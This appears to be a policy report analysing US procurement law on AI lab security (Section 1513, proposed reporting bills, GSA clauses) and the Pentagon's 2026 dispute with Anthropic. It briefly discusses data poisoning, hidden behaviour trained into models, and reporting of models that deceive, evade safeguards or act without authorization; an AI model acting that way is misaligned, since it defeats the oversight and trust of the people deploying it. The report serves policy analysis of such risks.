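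The Senate bill's 72-hour duty to report thefts of weights is weak evidence that the existing agreements lack such a duty, since it would be partly redundant if they had one. But senators who have not seen the agreements may not know what they require.

### What classified work requires

Although the texts are secret, one set of duties is predictable, because 32 CFR part 117, the operating manual of the National Industrial Security Program, governs companies' access to classified information. The company signs a standard security agreement with the government, DD Form 441, and needs a facility clearance, a finding that the company as a whole is eligible for access to classified information. It cannot apply for the clearance on its own; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager and security officers need clearances too, and the government examines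 whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company.

Employees need their own clearances and a need to see the information. Only US citizens are normally eligible, which matters for labs that recruit internationally. The company must also run an insider threat program and accept government security reviews. These duties are much stricter than those in SP 800-171 and include the kind of staff vetting that Thiergart and colleagues doubt companies can match on their own.

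Part 117 requires a company to request clearances for only as many employees as are needed for the classified work. Engineers who maintain a model on a secret network need clearances, but the researchers who trained it do not unless they also handle classified information. A lab may therefore have clearances for only a small team and rely on its ordinary hiring checks for everyone else.

Part 117 also does little to protect the original weights, because it covers the copy on the classified network but not the weights on the lab's own systems. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or had someone produce for it, and a commercial model's original weights do not qualify. If DoD had the lab train a version on classified data, that version probably would qualify.

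The separation also leaves a risk for the government, because a spy who cannot get into the classified network might tamper with the model earlier, while the lab is training it on a system that part 117 does not cover. DoD may test models before it installs them, or require the lab to protect its training data, but the public record does not show whether these agreements provide for either.

Part 117 also requires a cleared company to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, including those that do no classified work. A lab with a facility clearance would have to report it if it learned that a foreign spy had copied weights from its training cluster. The duty depends on the company recognizing the theft as possible espionage, and it does not require the company to secure the cluster. A large corporate group can also narrow its exposure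 by doing the classified work through a cleared subsidiary and formally excluding the parent from access to classified information.

CMMC adds no requirements on classified networks because the DFARS provision *Scope of subpart* limits it to contractors' unclassified systems and leaves the industrial security requirements unchanged. A lab that does both classified and unclassified work therefore operates under two sets of security rules.

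### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies also buy from the same companies, often through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. In 2025 GSA negotiated government-wide deals at very low prices through its OneGov program. GSA (2025) announced in August that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. GSA later added a discounted package of Google's Gemini and cloud services, and an agreement to offer xAI's Grok for $0.42 per agency. OpenAI and Meta also made deals.

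Prices this low give many more officials access to the models, but GSA's payments do little to fund better security. A company might still accept costly security terms to win future federal business, or it might decide that a $1 sale is not worth them.

GSA has tried to set common terms through a new contract clause, 552.239-7001. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on March 6 and would have applied to all GSA solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* lists among its provisions a requirement that cybersecurity incidents be reported within 72 hours to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft would also have given the government a broad license to use the systems and let GSA test them for "ideological neutrality". GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*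 (2026) reported that, after strong interest from contractors, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and delayed adding the clause to its main purchasing schedule.

GSA proposed a narrower revision on June 17. Its title now refers to safeguarding data within large language model systems, and it applies where such a model will process government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped the sweeping license, exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause.

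The revised clause's requirements would flow down through the whole supply chain, including to model developers that are not party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Suppose an agency buys a document search tool from a software firm, and the tool sends its queries to a lab's model. The lab would have to accept the terms even though it sold nothing to the government itself. If it refused, the software firm would need another model for its federal customers.

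The revised clause still centers on government data, so it has much the same limit as clause 7012. The June text is also only a proposal, and it will bind contractors only if GSA finalizes it and puts it into their contracts. Alston & Bird report that officials were still asking for practical improvements at a listening session in GSA's second round of consultation.

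## What has Congress told the Pentagon to require of its AI suppliers?

Congress has ordered the Department of Defense (DoD) to make its AI suppliers protect model weights, but DoD does not appear to have acted on the order yet. The order is Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which the president signed on December 18, 2025. It explicitly covers weights, source code and training methods, but only for AI systems that DoD acquires, and it sets no deadline for the new requirements. Two proposals from 2026 would add to it. One would give AI contractors nonbinding advice on insider threats, and the other would require the largest suppliers to report to DoD on how they protect their models, including models that DoD has never bought.

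### What Section 1513 covers

Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the covered technology is any AI system that DoD acquires, plus "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system". The components include:

- source code;
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it;
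- the data used in its development;
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness.

A commercial model's weights fall outside clause 7012 even if DoD uses the model every day. Section 1513 covers a model if DoD acquired it. DoD does not have to show that the weights are controlled technical information, that it paid for the training, or that the lab made the model for the government.

Section 1513 also covers methods and algorithms, which matters because 7012 does little to protect engineers' unwritten know-how. A framework under the section could require a lab to vet the people who know how it trained the acquired model, or to limit how much each of them knows.

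The duties would fall on a "covered entity", a company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under "a contract or other agreement" with DoD. "Other agreement" includes other transaction agreements (OTAs), such as most of DoD's 2025 awards to AI companies. The definition also covers a cloud company that hosts someone else's model for the military.

A covered entity must have its own agreement with DoD, so Section 1513 can miss subcontractors. If a lab keeps its weights on servers rented from a cloud company that has no such agreement, the lab is a covered entity but the cloud company is not, and neither is the staffing firm whose engineers maintain the servers. A similar problem arises when a lab signs through a subsidiary, as OpenAI and Google did in 2025. DoD could deal with both problems by making the signatory pass the requirements on, but Section 1513 does not require this.

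### Which models has DoD "acquired"?

Section 1513 does not define "acquired". If DoD takes delivery of a model and installs it on a military network, it has plainly acquired the model. If officials only send queries to a model on the lab's own servers, the lab could argue that DoD bought a service without acquiring the model. That argument is weaker because the government-wide procurement rules treat buying a service as an acquisition, and because Congress expressly included companies that host covered AI. But a cloud company can also host a model that DoD has licensed, so the reference to hosting does not establish that buying access to a model counts as acquiring it.

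In the earlier example, a lab runs its commercial model over aircraft maintenance records in an isolated enclave. Section 1513 might not apply there at all, because DoD bought the analysis, not the model. If DoD instead buys the model for its own analysts and the lab hosts it for them in the enclave, the enclave's copy of the weights is covered.

The lab's public serving fleet holds the same weights. Section 1513 covers the weights of an acquired system without limiting that to DoD's own copy, so DoD could require the lab to protect the fleet too. A lab's lawyers could argue that the framework doesn't extend to the public fleet. Congress described it as dealing with the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and with risks to the department from using them, and it wanted the resulting requirements "narrowly tailored".

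The broader reading, which covers the public fleet as well as the enclave, is better. Congress told DoD to scale security to the national security risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with", and a spy gets the same model by copying the weights from either place. Still, the text more clearly permits DoD to cover the fleet than requires it to.

Section 1513 does not cover an acquired model's unfinished successor on the training cluster, however capable it is, because DoD has not acquired the successor. Labs usually reuse code, data and methods from one model to the next, and anything that went into the acquired model is a covered component. A requirement to protect that material could therefore apply on the cluster, where researchers use it to build the successor, but it would not extend to the successor's own weights. If DoD later buys the successor, its weights and training data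 become covered, but by then training is over and a thief may already have a copy.

### The risks and the strictest requirements

The framework must cover physical security as well as cybersecurity. The risks Congress named include counterfeit parts, data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), tampering with AI systems, and the exposure or theft of systems or data. The framework must also cover monitoring and incident reporting.

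The list also includes insider threats, but only in an item about "the workforce of the Department of Defense", and it doesn't mention a lab's own employees. DoD can still address the risk they pose, since the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security and an employee can steal or tamper with a model. But the gap is odd, and both of the 2026 proposals try to fill it.

The most demanding part concerns what Congress called "extreme security risks". The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements on contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which federal law defines as computer systems that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command. That level of protection is well above SP 800-171 and closer to SL5, the top of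 RAND's scale.

Congress also told DoD that, "to the maximum extent feasible", the framework should draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing schemes, including CMMC. This is in tension with the other instruction. Even the highest level of CMMC falls short of the protection for national security systems, and the July pause has left only self-assessments at the two lower levels. If DoD simply added AI requirements to CMMC as it now stands, a lab would be assessing its own defenses against foreign intelligence services.

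### From framework to contract

A framework does not bind a supplier by itself, so Section 1513 orders DoD to amend DFARS "or take other similar action, to require covered entities to implement the best practices". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes this as a direction to put the framework into both DFARS and CMMC, but the text allows an alternative to DFARS and requires the CMMC link only as far as feasible.

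DoD needs the alternative to amending DFARS, though it could be read as a loophole, because OTAs are exempt from DFARS. An amended clause would not by itself bind a lab that supplies the military under an OTA, so DoD would have to instruct the officials who negotiate OTAs to include the same terms. It could also use a class deviation, as it did for its cybersecurity clauses in July. A deviation would be quicker than a formal rule and easier to withdraw. Advice alone would not satisfy the law, because whatever DoD does must "require" suppliers to act.

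Congress limited how burdensome the requirements could be. DoD must, as far as practicable, tailor them to the technology and the company's task, so that a firm that only stores a model does not have to meet rules written for training one. DoD must also weigh costs against benefits, in particular "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of reducing security risks.

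DoD does this weighing when it carries out the order to impose requirements, so the natural reading is that it affects how strict the requirements are but does not let DoD skip them. A defense secretary who thinks delay is very harmful could still comply by imposing requirements close to the minimum.

The weighing also gives DoD a reason to write requirements that go beyond the military's own copy of a lab's weights, because DoD must count benefits to the national security and technological leadership of the United States as well as to itself. If a foreign state copied the weights from the lab's public servers, the country would lose something even if every military copy stayed safe.

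### What DoD has done so far

The only fixed date in Section 1513 was for a progress report, which DoD had to give the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The law does not require DoD to publish the report. As of December 2026, no version of the report, the framework or any draft rule appears to be public. The July class deviation could have changed the standard clauses, but it kept the old definitions.

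Congress set no deadline for DoD to create the framework. It did require a detailed implementation plan with timelines, milestones and funding, but the plan is part of the framework, so DoD need not produce it any sooner. Crowell & Moring warned in January that CMMC, which also began with an NDAA provision, in the fiscal year 2020 law, took years to come into effect. The House's bill for fiscal year 2027 contains a section on the "backlog of open cases" in DFARS, so a proposed AI clause might have to wait behind many others.

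On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that included the line "speed wins" and directed the department to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, see these lines as a worrying preview of how DoD will weigh security against speed. They suggest that Congress may have to keep checking that the department takes threats such as tampering seriously.

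The memo is suggestive but not strong evidence on this point. Alignment concerns whether a model behaves as its makers intend, not whether a spy can copy it, and a department that wants to win an AI race has good reason to stop competitors from stealing models. DoD's conduct since then is stronger evidence. Its July pause of CMMC shows that it will give up outside checks when suppliers find them burdensome. A June 5 presidential memorandum also gave the defense secretary 120 days to update procurement to ensure "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors. A new security clause that delayed those purchases would conflict with that instruction.

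Other parts of the 2026 law have firmer dates but affect suppliers less:

- *Section 1512.* *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave DoD 180 days to adopt a policy for its own AI, covering threats such as tampering and model extraction. A review of the department's practices was due on August 31, 2026.
- *Section 1533.* A DoD team must produce a standard way to assess the models the department uses, including security requirements under FedRAMP. It has until June 2027, and DoD need not finish assessing its major systems until January 2028.
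- *Section 6601.* The National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The NSA guidance comes closest to addressing the theft of model weights, but it isn't binding. DoD could save itself work by adopting it as the technical content of the Section 1513 framework.

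### The Jackson amendment

In June 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed an amendment to the House version of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue guidance on reducing insider threats, espionage and other personnel risks at AI contractors. Within a year, DoD would also have to assess those risks and update the guidance accordingly. A report to Congress would be due by July 1, 2028.

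The amendment's guidance would have to identify which jobs, models, training infrastructure and systems need extra security, and recommend measures according to how sensitive each person's access is. It would cover vetting, access controls, auditing, monitoring and the detection of unusual behavior. The amendment is also broader in subject than Section 1513, because it extends to "associated development infrastructure" and does not depend on DoD having acquired the model. It has no minimum contract value and covers any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for DoD and has access to AI systems, models or related technical information.

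The weakness is a clause stating that the amendment does not require contractors to adopt any measure in the guidance, so a lab could adopt none of them and keep its contracts.

Voluntary guidance can sometimes help. Contracting officials could copy parts of it into an OTA, and a lab that already wanted to vet its staff more closely could cite it when employees objected. But the precedent is discouraging, since Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels without the accompanying measures. Guidance also does nothing to reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic describes.

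It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The Armed Services Committee's version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has no section on insider threats at AI contractors, but the committee reported that version on June 15 and the amendment's text dates from June 18. The House could have added the amendment between then and July 22, when it passed the bill.

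### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to make large suppliers tell DoD about their security. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act became news in October 2026, but its central language was already in Section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on June 15. The senators' bill's order to issue regulations, as quoted by Vincent, matches Section 1634 word for word.

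The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks said that adversaries were trying to steal American technology and that the bill would give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats. The bill covers both dangerous behavior by models and theft of them.

A company would have to report if it meets two conditions. It must have, or be seeking, DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a developer that has. The spending of parent and sister companies counts, so a lab cannot avoid the spending threshold by signing through a small subsidiary.

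A contractor can also be covered because it uses another developer's model. If a software company with a $150 million defense contract built its product on a model from a lab that has no dealings with DoD, the company would have to report on that model, and DoD could require it to get the necessary information from the lab. The legal duty would stay with the software company, so a lab that refused to answer would break no rule, though it might lose the company's business.

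The $100 million condition is somewhat ambiguous because the 2025 awards had ceilings far above the money DoD committed at signing. Section 1634 refers to the "total value" of the contracts, which more naturally means the ceiling, but a company near the threshold would have reason to argue otherwise.

Section 1513 applies to "a contract or other agreement", but Section 1634 refers only to contracts. If DoD read "contracts" to mean only procurement contracts, the bill would not cover the other transaction agreements (OTAs) that the department has used for its best-known AI awards. Adding "or other agreement" to Section 1634 would remove the doubt.

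**What they would have to report.** DoD would have 180 days to write regulations, which would have to require companies to describe:

- their policies and practices on vetting staff, insider threats, access and supply chains;
- their measures against the theft, tampering or sabotage of any model or its weights;
- any known or suspected material incident affecting a model's security, including espionage, unauthorized access and the poisoning of training data;
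- the capabilities and misuse risks of their most powerful models that are relevant to defense;
- worrying behavior by a model, such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorization.

A company that met the bill's conditions would have to explain the circumstances in which contractors, subcontractors, cloud providers and other third parties can access its models, weights or training infrastructure, and what controls apply to them. DoD would learn how the company decides whom to let in, though not necessarily the names of those people. The requirement covers the route that intruders used in the April breach at Anthropic, and a company would have to describe such arrangements before anything went wrong.

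Several of these duties apply to "any" model, whether or not DoD has acquired it. The reports on theft and sabotage would therefore include the successor model on a lab's training cluster, which Section 1513 does not cover. But DoD would receive only reports, so a lab with poor defenses could comply by describing them accurately. Section 1634 would not require labs to vet employees, and its heading refers only to "voluntary guidance" on good security.

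This information may be more useful than it sounds, because companies would have to submit it with their bids. Officials could then compare the security of rival labs before choosing one, which they have no routine way of doing now. The sponsors' comments do not address the risk that foreign intelligence services would try to obtain the information, since DoD would hold descriptions of how every large AI supplier protects its weights.

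At least once every 90 days, a company would have to certify that the information in its bid remained "accurate and complete in all material respects". Labs change their systems and staff constantly, so someone senior would have to check every quarter whether the bid still described the company accurately.

The duty refers back to information that the company gave when it bid. The eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 would have made no such submission, so they would have nothing to certify unless they bid for something new. The bill sets only the minimum content of the regulations, so DoD could require existing suppliers to file a first report, but would not have to.

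A company would have to notify DoD within 72 hours of becoming aware of anything that presents "an acute national security risk to the United States". The notice would have to state, as far as the company knew, when and how the incident happened, which model it affected, and whether anyone had accessed, altered or taken weights, training data, source code or safety systems. It would also have to estimate the effect on military operations and list what the company had done in response.

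Clause 7012 also has a 72-hour deadline, but the duty under Section 1634 would apply regardless of where or how the theft happened. An employee who passed on weights by hand could trigger it, just as a hacker could. So could an attempt to get sensitive information about a model, which might include training methods, if the risk was acute.

Less urgent matters would have a longer deadline. According to Vincent, companies would have to report material vulnerabilities in a model, or worrying conduct by it, within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. If a lab found strange behavior and spent three weeks deciding whether it was material, the seven days would start after those three weeks. The lab would also make the first judgment about whether a risk is acute. Companies with cautious lawyers would probably report too much, and others would have room to report late.

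The proposals differ from Section 1513 in how much they cover and how much they demand:

| | Section 1513 | Jackson amendment | Section 1634 (Banks–Gillibrand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, with no public framework | Proposed; adoption by the House unclear | Proposed |
| Companies | Those with a DoD agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI | Contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for DoD | Those with AI contracts of $100 million or more that meet the $1 billion research test or use the model of a developer that does |
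| Models | Those DoD acquires, with their code, data and methods | Sensitive AI systems and the infrastructure for developing them | Any model the company develops or uses, for most duties |
| Duty | Follow DoD's security requirements, once they exist | None | Report, certify every 90 days and give notice of incidents |

Of the three provisions, only Section 1513 could force a supplier to improve its security, but it covers the narrowest range of models. None of the three applies Section 1513's requirements to every model that a large supplier would have to report on under Section 1634, though Congress could extend them that far.

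### Where the fiscal year 2027 bill stands

The Senate committee's bill contains other sections on AI suppliers. Section 1654 concerns biosecurity requirements for the AI models that DoD buys, and Section 1652 concerns an AI "functional bill of materials", a kind of parts list. Section 1655 would have DoD prototype secure AI data centers. If the prototypes worked, they could give labs a design for protecting training clusters that had been tested at government expense. Section 1642 concerns security standards for DoD's own AI agents.

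The House committee's bill has less on suppliers' security. Section 1502 would set up a DoD program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and Section 230 would pilot automated tools for monitoring data security in AI systems. Other sections are meant to make buying faster or simpler, including a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models. Section 803 would limit certain contract clauses for commercial products and services, which could make it harder to write AI security terms into purchases of commercial models, depending on which clauses it covers.

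The House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill. By mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that text with the version the House passed.

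Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, so there is no final text. Negotiators from the two chambers normally settle the differences, and in several recent years they have done so without the full Senate passing its own version. Section 1634 could therefore become law without a separate Senate vote, but the House negotiators would have to accept it, and the House committee's bill had no equivalent.

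If the Banks–Gillibrand bill and the Jackson amendment do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and have to start again in the new Congress. Section 1513 will remain in force, and DoD will still owe Congress a framework.

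## How much can the government demand as a buyer?

The government can ask a supplier for almost any security measure, but what it gets depends on the law behind the demand, how much its business is worth to the supplier, and what happens if they stop working together. The law leaves room for broad demands if Congress acts. The government's spending gives it much less leverage, because defense awards are tiny compared with the leading labs' commercial sales. The risk of such a split became real in 2026, when the Department of Defense (DoD) fell out with Anthropic.

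### A purchasing rule can cover a whole company

The standard cybersecurity clauses in defense contracts cover only the systems that handle government information. Congress can write a purchasing rule that goes further, as it did in Section 889 of the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment. One part of Section 889 bars agencies from buying the equipment. Another part, in force since August 13, 2020 under an interim rule in the Federal Register (2020), bars them from entering into, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses it.

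Section 889 applies even if the company's use of the banned equipment is unrelated to the government's purchase, as SamSearch, a website for government contractors, points out. Suppose a lab sells an agency a chatbot subscription and runs its training cluster over Huawei network equipment, in a building where nobody does government work. If the equipment is a substantial or essential part of the cluster, the agency cannot sign the contract unless an exception or waiver applies. Section 889 therefore already covers the training cluster for one narrow kind of risk, while clause 7012 leaves the cluster out. Section 889 can also cover computers the lab rents, because it applies to services that rely on the banned equipment.

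A security rule modeled on Section 889 would have to close some gaps. Section 889's ban on use binds the company that makes the offer but not its affiliates, so a lab that sells through a subsidiary, as OpenAI and Google did in 2025, could argue that the rule does not cover the parent company's cluster. Contractors check their own compliance through a "reasonable inquiry", which does not have to include an audit. They also do not have to pass the ban on use down to subcontractors.

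Section 889 is easy to apply because it names five Chinese manufacturers, and the test is whether a company uses their equipment. Good security is harder to define. If Congress barred contracts with any lab below SL4, someone would have to decide what SL4 requires, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Congress also gave contractors two years' notice of the ban on use, though replacing routers is much less work than making a data center resistant to state hackers.

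Huawei sued over Section 889, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, partly because nobody has a constitutional right to sell to the government. Congress has since used the fiscal year 2026 NDAA to ban government purchases of certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek, as Basumallik and colleagues note. The current overhaul of the procurement rules also merges the Section 889 declarations with those for other supply chain bans, according to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress could add an AI security condition to these requirements without creating a new process.

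### What can a president require without Congress?

A president who wanted to impose such a condition without Congress would probably use the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act. It lets the president prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system for buying and managing property and services. Courts have sometimes read that power broadly. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let President Carter require contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines because he could plausibly expect the policy to hold down the government's costs.

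The hardest test of the government's power as a buyer came in September 2021, when President Biden ordered agencies to put a COVID-19 safety clause into their contracts. The guidance behind the clause required contractors' staff to get vaccinated unless they had a medical or religious exemption. The requirement covered everyone who worked on a federal contract, and people at the same workplace who did no federal work. The government argued that a vaccinated workforce would lose fewer days to illness and so deliver more efficiently.

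Three appeals courts ruled against the order at a preliminary stage, for somewhat different reasons:

- The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, read the act as concerned with the efficiency of the government's own purchasing system, not with making contractors more efficient.
- The Eleventh Circuit, in the southeast, accepted that agencies can specify the features of what they buy, but did not think that a general vaccination rule was a specification of that kind.
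- The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, feared that the government's theory had no limit. On the same reasoning, it observed, a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the leading labs, disagreed and upheld the order in April 2023. Biden revoked the order the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never decided the question. The Ninth Circuit has since become less receptive to this use of the act, ruling in 2024 against a minimum wage that Biden had set for contractors.

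An order on AI security would be easier to defend than the vaccine order, at least in part. If a spy corrupts a model during training, the government receives a defective product, so a rule against tampering is close to an ordinary product specification. A rule against theft is harder to justify that way, because the government's copy works just as well after someone steals another one, though a thief could study the stolen copy for weaknesses. An order to protect an unfinished successor model that no agency has agreed to buy would be the hardest to justify. The government would then be using a contract for one product to regulate the rest of the company's business, which comes close to what troubled the courts in the vaccine cases.

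Defenders of such an order could answer that the courts in the vaccine mandate cases were worried about a president regulating public health, which is mostly a state matter, while protecting against foreign spies is plainly a federal job. The argument is reasonable, but the Procurement Act concerns efficient purchasing, not espionage.

This doubt concerns orders that apply to all contractors at once. An official can still negotiate security terms in a particular agreement, since the company can refuse them. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA is also unaffected, because Congress itself gave that order.

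### What are the contracts worth to a lab?

Even a lawful demand has to be worth accepting, and the 2025 awards are small. Each is capped at $200 million over about two years, so OpenAI and Anthropic together could receive at most about $200 million a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at about $100 billion by July 2026. The awards would therefore supply about 0.2% of their revenue if DoD spent every dollar.

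If the two companies had equal revenue, $100 million would be about 18 hours of sales for each. A lab that accepted a security duty to win the award would lose money if the duty cost it one day's sales every year.

The comparison is rough. Annualized revenue scales up recent sales to a full year, and the awards were a larger share of revenue when the companies signed in mid-2025, because their revenue was much lower then. But the ceilings also overstate what the government committed. DoD committed only about $2 million to each company at signing, and the combined $4 million is 0.004% of the July figure.

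The best reply is that labs do not sell to the government mainly for the payments. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which suggests it wanted something other than revenue. Government approval helps a lab sell elsewhere, and it takes time to earn. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against DoD, records that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government also approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. A lab that has spent that long qualifying will be reluctant to give up its approval.

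The same ruling gives some idea of what the wider defense market is worth to Anthropic. Many defense contractors use Claude in their own products, and Anthropic estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the maximum its award could pay in a year. More than a hundred corporate customers also contacted the company because they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

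Anthropic made that estimate to win a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it. The government pointed instead to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. The judge gave those reports little weight because she had temporarily blocked the government's measures by then.

The reply is right about the size of the market, but the government cannot simply use that market as leverage. Much of the loss would have come from forbidding defense contractors to deal with Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed the defense secretary to do that. Under ordinary purchasing rules, DoD can withhold its own money, keep a supplier's products out of its systems and specify what its contractors deliver. Congress would have to pass a law like Section 889 to make a lab's access to the whole defense industry depend on its security.

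### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute began over how DoD could use Claude. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, while they were discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, DoD told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

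On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which DoD buys AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, DoD would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility that DoD might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

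Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and allowed six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That went further than Section 889, which bars contractors from using certain equipment but not from all trade with its manufacturer.

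DoD formalized the designation in letters that Anthropic received on March 4. That day, the under secretary handling the talks emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, DoD's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into its contracts with the defense industry. Anthropic was not among the eight companies whose agreements DoD announced on May 1. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DoD switch suppliers. Anthropic challenged the designation and the wider bans in court.

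### Two laws, two courts, two answers

DoD relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision of the 2011 NDAA on sabotage of DoD's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
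| Early ruling | Judge blocked the government's measures, March 26 | Court refused to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For DoD by 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that DoD had misused Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the section as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism.

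Lin distinguished between the government as a buyer and as a regulator. Courts give an agency more latitude when it refuses or ends a contract, even where the contractor's speech is involved. The bans on Anthropic went far beyond DoD's own contracts, so she applied the stricter standard for government regulation of the public. She added that DoD may choose any AI supplier it likes, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude.

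The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted DoD's fears, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks DoD considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May. At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, which reported both remarks.

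The evidence in California undercut DoD's original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. The company cannot reach or change a model after DoD installs it, and DoD tests each new version first. The remaining risk was a hidden flaw in a future version. Tests can miss behavior that a developer has trained into a model, but this risk exists with every supplier. A spy or disloyal employee at any of the eight companies could do what DoD feared from Anthropic. If models are black boxes, DoD has more reason to demand secure training from all its suppliers than to exclude one.

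For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets DoD keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

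### What happens to security duties after a break?

Some of a seller's duties continue after the sale. A cleared company's security agreement with the government stays in force for as long as the company holds classified material. But the agreement exists to protect that material, so little is left to enforce once the company has returned or destroyed it.

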